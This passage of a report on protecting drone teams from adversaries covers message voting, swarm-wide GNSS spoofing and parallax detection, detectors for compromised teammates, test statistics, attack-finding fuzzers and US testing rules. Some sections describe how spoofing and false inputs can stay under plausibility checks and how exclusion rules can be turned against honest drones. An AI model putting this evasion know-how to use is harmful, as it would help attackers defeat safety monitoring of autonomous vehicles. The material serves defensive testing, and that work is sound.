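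*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense for trained policies that uses a vote within each agent. During training, the agent learns to act on a random selection of k messages. Once trained, it computes an action for every possible selection of k messages and takes the most common one, or the median if actions are continuous, like speeds.

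In a team of nine, each agent receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two of the messages are false, 15 pairs are honest and 13 contain at least one false message. An action with 14 or more votes must therefore have at least one vote from an honest pair. This guarantees that the agent takes an action it might have taken on honest messages, though not necessarily the best one.

The attacker must control fewer than half the messages, but that is not enough to guarantee a choice among separate actions. If the honest pairs split their votes among several actions, none may reach 14 votes, and the guarantee does not apply to that step. For the median, honest selections must make up more than half of all selections, which limits how many messages a drone can use at once. In a team of five with one liar, only three of the six pairs are honest, which is exactly half, so each drone would have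 to act on single messages.

In simulations of nine agents gathering food and of ten agents managing stocks of goods, one or two false messages hardly lowered the reward of an agent with this defence. Under strong attacks, undefended agents and agents with adversarial training sometimes did worse than agents that ignored all messages.

Trimming and voting both need several honest messages about the same thing. Five drones can compare their altitude readings, but only drone 3 measures its own battery charge. If it reports a false charge, its teammates have no second report to check it against.

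### When every drone is wrong in the same way

The counting rules also assume that honest drones are right. The drones would notice false satellite signals from a single antenna, but an attack called GNSS-WASP uses a separate transmitter for each satellite. It can shift a whole team by nearly the same amount without a separate signal for each drone. If two reported positions both shift by c, the difference between them, zᵢ − zⱼ, stays the same, so comparing the drones' positions with each other cannot reveal a shift that is exactly the same for all of them.

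In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) simulated such a shift with eight drones and a standard autopilot. The false position moved by 20 cm per second and carried the drones about 10 m off course. In 20 runs, none of the autopilots' built-in alarms went off. Two published checks that compare positions with measured distances between drones did little better than guessing.

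Monitoring each drone's own residuals worked better. It detected all 20 attacked flights at each speed from 2 to 20 cm per second, but only one in ten at 0.5 cm per second. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten undisturbed flights, and an alarm does not give the drones their true positions.

A team can recover its true positions only if some drones have a reference that does not depend on satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. Radio measurements of the distances between drones give the shape of the team, and the drones with references fix where that shape lies. With references on four of the eight drones, the method located the other four to within 0.39 m. It needs a majority of the references to be uncompromised. In a separate test, the error was 0.31 m with a quarter of the references compromised and 2.27 m with half compromised.

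The 0.39 m result comes from an artificial reference, made by adding random error to the true position. Park and Yoo also used simulated camera images, which gave an error of 0.07 m, but over a drift of 3.2 m. Beyond about 4 m, the landmarks left the camera's view.

*Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026) uses the fact that real attacks do not produce exactly the same shift for every drone. Signals from a satellite 20,000 km away arrive as an almost flat wave. A transmitter at distance d produces a curved wave, which reaches a drone at distance q from the middle of the team later than a flat wave would, by the time light takes to travel about q²/(2d). For d = 5 km and q = 45 m, that distance is 20 cm. The attacker cannot remove this difference by changing the timing, because any delay affects all the drones equally.

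In simulations, 16 drones flying straight detected the attack in 13 to 60 per cent of ten-second windows. When they turned in formation and had receivers that measure frequency shifts precisely, they detected it every time. The countermeasure proposed with GNSS-WASP had a detection rate of at most 5 per cent. A more distant transmitter can still escape detection, but the distance it needs grows with the square of the team's width. In the woodland search, where the outer drones fly 200 m from the middle, the path difference could reach 4 m, but the drones would have to know their relative positions very precisely over those 200 m.

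### Actions against expectation

None of these checks stops a compromised drone that reports truthfully but does harm by how it flies. But teammates can compare its actions with what the normal policy would do.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a network in each agent to predict a teammate's next action from the agent's own observations. The prediction is a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how far and in which directions normal actions vary. The observed action a then gets the score

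z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

The score is 0 when a teammate takes the predicted action and falls as the action departs from it. If the prediction model is right, a healthy teammate's average score is −d/2, where d is the number of values in an action. For a drone that chooses a speed in each of two directions, the average is −1. Because this average does not depend on the situation, the agent can keep a running sum of deviations from it. The sum tracks deviations both above and below the average, so it also reacts to a teammate that matches the prediction more closely than a healthy one would.

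In four simulated tasks, the detector's AUC was above 0.95 against the most damaging attacks, meaning it rated a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random normal one over 95% of the time. Subtler attacks are harder to detect but tend to do less harm.

The guarantee behind the score assumes that the predictions are accurate and that some teammate can see each drone's actions. A drone that circles out of sight can't be tested, and a drone may fail the test because it turns back from a power line that only it has seen. In *Robust Information Sharing for a Decentralized Team of UAVs in Systems Toolkit*, Wu, Carr and colleagues simulate a simpler case, in which surveillance drones look for members that leave their planned flight paths. A fixed plan makes deviations easier to recognise, but a search team has to change its plan when a battery runs low.

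Excluding a drone is riskier than raising an alarm. Suppose that one mission in 100 includes a compromised drone, and that a detector catches it 95 per cent of the time but flags an honest drone in 5 per cent of the other missions. In 100 missions the team would exclude about one compromised drone and five honest ones. An opponent who knows the exclusion rule can also exploit it, for example by falsifying an honest drone's position until its teammates expel it. The team then loses a drone that the opponent did not have to destroy or take over, and compromised drones make up a larger share of the next vote.

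### Flying on without trust

A team that cannot tell which source is wrong needs to fly in a way that relies less on the doubtful information. For a single drone, *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) describes the usual response, which is to ignore satellite positions once the detector reports an attack and navigate by inertial sensors and camera. Without satellite positions to correct it, the drone's position estimate drifts over a long flight, so the drone may have enough time to get home but not to finish the search.

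If the messages are in doubt, the drones in the woodland search could stop accepting claims and handovers, and each search its own strip. The drawback is that no other drone takes over when one really fails. If the whole strip then goes unsearched, the chance of a find in one sweep falls from 40 to 32 per cent. But a compromised drone can then leave only its own strip unsearched, because its messages no longer affect where the others search.

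Independent search does not help against false positions, and it makes collisions more of a concern because the drones no longer rely on each other's reports. Neighbouring drones could instead be separated by height, with drones 1, 3 and 5 at 80 m and drones 2 and 4 at 90 m. They would then stay apart even if satellite positions and radio messages were false, provided that their barometers worked. Separating them horizontally would take much more room, because two neighbours with opposite errors of 60 m would need an extra 120 m, which is more than the width of a strip.

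The drones would have to agree on these heights and rules before take-off, since they could not trust a message telling them to switch. Each drone could then switch based on its own evidence, and its neighbours could largely predict what it would do. An opponent may trigger the fallback by jamming or by sending obviously false messages, so the team must be able to tolerate the resulting loss of performance. The simulated system of Homaei and colleagues, for example, lost far more data by falling back on old reports than it did without a defence.

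## How can one test whether a team would withstand an adversary?

A drone maker that has added trimmed averaging, a drift alarm and a fallback plan still doesn't know whether its team would withstand an attack. The maker can measure ordinary reliability well by running many missions with random weather, starting positions and faults and counting the failures, but this reveals little about what an opponent could do.

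### What 300 clean runs prove

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 runs, this chance is 5 per cent when p is just under 1 per cent. Testers who see no failure in 300 runs can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

If 0.5 per cent of conditions make the team fail, the test misses all of them about 22 per cent of the time, since 0.995³⁰⁰ is about 0.22. The woodland search could easily have such a weakness. A brief random disturbance coincides with a handover in about 1 mission out of 90. If only errors in one direction do harm, about 1 mission in 180 fails, or about 0.56 per cent.

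Testers would need about 600 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a weakness that affects 1 condition in 200. For a weakness that affects 1 condition in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 runs, which would take 15,000 flight hours if each run lasted half an hour.

A team that fails once in 200 missions may be good enough when the failures come from bad weather and worn parts. But the 1 per cent limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the test, and an adversary changes that mix. An opponent who recognises handovers and knows the harmful direction can produce the rare case on every mission.

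Testers therefore have to search for failures as well as sample runs at random. If the search finds nothing, they still need the random runs to estimate the failure rate, and a better search might find a failure.

### A fair comparison

A sound test runs the same team through the same missions under four treatments. Each mission has the same location for the lost walker, the same wind and the same starting battery charge under all four, so that less of the difference in results is due to chance.

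| Treatment | What happens | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | nothing | normal performance, including what the defence costs |
| Random noise | errors of random timing and direction, within the budget | the harm that comes from the size of the errors alone |
| Faults | random drones fail, as many and for as long as the budget allows | whether spare drones and handovers work |
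| Strategic adversary | an attacker spends the same budget as it likes | the harm that comes from choosing |

Without equal budgets, the last row could look worst simply because the attacker was allowed to do more.

The adversary should attack observations, messages and outcome feedback separately, then in pairs, then all together, which makes seven combinations. Running each combination once with noise and once with an adversary, and adding the undisturbed and faulty teams, gives 16 sets of runs. At 300 runs per set, the test takes 4,800 missions or 2,400 hours of flying, so most runs have to be simulated. Real flights can then repeat the most damaging cases.

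To find out whether the three inputs reinforce one another, testers can calculate

I = L(all three) − L(observations) − L(messages) − L(outcomes),

where L is the loss compared with the undisturbed team, and each input keeps its own budget throughout. A positive I means that the combined attack does more harm than its parts add up to. This takes patience: if all the sets of runs are equally noisy and independent, I needs four times as many runs as a single loss for the same precision. The budgets also have to be small. If false messages alone already ruin every mission, nothing can add to the loss, and I comes out negative or zero whatever the inputs do to one another.

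The attacker should know the defence. Testers freeze the finished team, then let the attacker study its alarms and voting rules and practise against it. They should also run the same attacker against the team with its defence switched off. If the attacker does little damage even then, it is too weak for the defended team's good result to show much about the defence. If testers try 20 attackers and keep the most harmful one, they need to measure its damage again on new missions, because the highest of 20 scores is partly luck. Repeating the test with attackers that have less access indicates how much an opponent has to know to do damage.

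The test should include at least one attack that is new to the designers, because teams trained against the Wolfpack attack lost most of their battles against a later method.

The attack should also end partway through some missions, so that testers can measure how long the team takes to recover and what it has lost for good. The drones must keep their maps and records when the attack ends, because their position estimates may be correct again within seconds while their maps still show unsearched ground as searched.

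These results apply only to the version tested. Li and colleagues found that in 9 of 18 tasks, training settings, such as the learning rate, influenced performance and robustness more than the choice of learning algorithm. A manufacturer that retrains its drones with different settings cannot assume that the old results still hold.

### Conditions that must always hold

Average reward is a poor measure of whether a team would withstand an adversary. In the woodland search, leaving one strip unsearched lowers the chance of a find in one sweep from 40 to 32 per cent. Even if an attack did this on every mission, testers comparing 300 attacked runs with 300 undisturbed ones would barely detect it, since chance alone produces differences of about 4 percentage points. If the attack did this on one mission in ten, the average would fall by only 0.8 points, and testers would need about 30,000 runs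 of each kind to detect the drop.

It is much easier to check directly whether every strip has an owner. With the same attack succeeding on one mission in ten, about 30 of the 300 attacked runs would break that condition, and each would show when it happened. For the five-drone search, three conditions cover most of the failures described so far:

| Condition | A violation |
|---|---|
| Every unfinished strip has exactly one owner | for more than 10 seconds, no drone or more than one drone has the strip down as its own |
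| Drones keep their minimum spacing | two drones come within 50 m of each other |
| A drone marks ground as searched only after its camera has covered it | the maps show searched ground that no camera passed over |

The failed handover between drones 2 and 4 breaks the first condition, because each drone has the other recorded as owner. The alternating position errors break the second by bringing neighbours within 20 m of each other sideways. A compromised drone 3 that circles out of sight and reports its strip as finished breaks only the third.

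Testers have to check these conditions against the true positions. A simulator provides them, but on a real range the testers need tracking that doesn't depend on the drones' own receivers or reports, which the attack may have falsified. The limits of 10 seconds and 50 m are examples, and a real team would need limits that suit its speed and size.

Reward can rise while safety gets worse, as it did in the attacks by Zhu and colleagues. Checking the three conditions is not enough either, because five drones that hover over their own strips all day satisfy them without completing a mission. Testers therefore need to report both completed missions and violations, including how long each violation lasted or how close the drones came.

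### Programs that look for weaknesses

A search program can also use conditions like these to look for violations. Suppose the smallest gap between two drones is 80 m in one simulated run and 55 m in another. Both runs pass, but the second is closer to a violation, so the program makes small changes to that run and tries again. Software testers call repeatedly changing inputs *fuzzing*.

Early work searched for environments that would be difficult for a swarm, without including an adversary. In *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017) noted that people often considered robot swarms dependable on little evidence, and that hardly any literature existed on testing them.

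In 2022, *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, by Jung, Ahad and colleagues, tested swarms against opponents. Its program looks for logic flaws, situations in which a swarm's rules lead it astray even though the software runs as written. A mission can go wrong without anything crashing, so the program needs a signal other than crashes to guide it. *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis*, a University of Virginia dissertation, describes the signal it uses, the "degree of causal contribution". This measures how differently a drone would have behaved if a particular influence, such as an obstacle, had been absent. The program uses the measure as feedback for its next tests.

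SwarmFuzz, by Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), is the earlier version of their program that falsifies one drone's GPS position to send another drone off course.

Two later tools refine the search. *RSFuzz* (2024) sends simulated attack drones to interfere with a swarm without touching it. It turns constraints on the swarm's behaviour into a single robustness score for the swarm's state, and uses that score to guide the choice of the next test. Raven, the tool in *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, injects false data into the collision avoidance of several robots. Some of its attacks use as few false inputs as possible. Others stay within normal sensor noise and consistent over time and space, so that simple plausibility checks would not detect them.

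Raven's tests went further than most because they used real palm-sized quadrotors, called Crazyflies, as well as two simulators. A single false input could push robots off course or make them collide. The tests covered two collision-avoidance methods, ORCA and GLAS, and exposed five design flaws.

All four attack-finding programs test teams rather than single drones, so they are the closest existing match to the comparison described above. They cover only part of it, because each searches one kind of interference and none falsifies the outcomes from which a team learns. For trained teams, an attacker trained against the frozen policy serves much the same purpose as these programs.

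### DARPA's red team

Official testing has moved towards deliberate attacks, but mostly on single machines. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called SABER to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, researchers usually test attacks on AI under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, so the security risks of AI systems in operation "remain largely unknown". ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reports that the programme covers autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within about one to three years.

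SABER's design has two features of a good comparison. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about its targets, to examine how much access matters, and must consider effects on several sensors. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that "we haven't fully explored" how an adversary could combine different attacks.

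The targets in the FAQ are a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser instrument, and an uncrewed aircraft with colour and thermal cameras. Testing an attack that combines false images from two cameras on one aircraft is useful, but it would not show whether five aircraft with slightly different false images still agree on which aircraft searches which strip.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

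The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testing must go beyond random reliability runs and include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. The directive lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and supply-chain infiltration among the causes of failure, so a maker can't dismiss a failure caused by spoofing as outside the specification.

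It may also require a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon, before development and again before use, if the countermeasures that officials expect from an opponent change substantially. Weapons for which an operator selects the targets, like most of the drone teams in Ukraine, would not need that review but would still need testing. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not cover the section on testing.

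The directive does not mention teams or swarms. Testers could treat a whole team as one weapon system, and the requirement to analyse emergent behaviour supports that reading, but the directive does not require them to check whether drones agree with one another. It also leaves officials to set the number of runs and the maximum failure rate. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the woodland search.

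*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That system would probably include an unarmed scout whose false observation sends armed drones to the wrong place.

A team that learns during service may also change after passing its tests, so the results may no longer apply. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that changes to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning, require renewed testing. If a team updates its policy after every mission, testers probably could not keep up without automating much of the work.

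These rules may be about to change, or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by early September) and a review every year after that. In mid-2026, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, still gave the January 2023 text. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked what safeguards would apply if it shortened testing. Annual revision could help if it added new attacks to the tests, but a faster timetable leaves less time for the searches that find rare failures.

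### Somewhere to jam

Simulation can't establish how real receivers and radios behave under jamming, and most small companies have nowhere to test this. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) describes a four-day trial in Alaska in June 2025, where five companies tested drones and radios against simulated electronic warfare. For most of them, it was the first flight outside a laboratory. Several struggled at first to follow their routes and hold their targets, partly because of jamming and partly because their technology was less mature than expected.

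The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran the trial, has since set up a group to widen access to test ranges. One obstacle is that tests interfering with satellite navigation or communications need approval under the rules of the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission. The trial tested whether individual products could cope with jamming, which is a reasonable place to start because a team's coordination can't be tested if its drones can't hold a route.

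Makers can test part of a team's resistance to attack without a jamming range by feeding false positions and messages into the drones' software during a flight. This broadcasts no false signals, and it can give each drone a different error, which a single spoofing antenna can't do. The method tests the team's decisions under attack, but not whether an adversary could get those errors past the drones' receivers.
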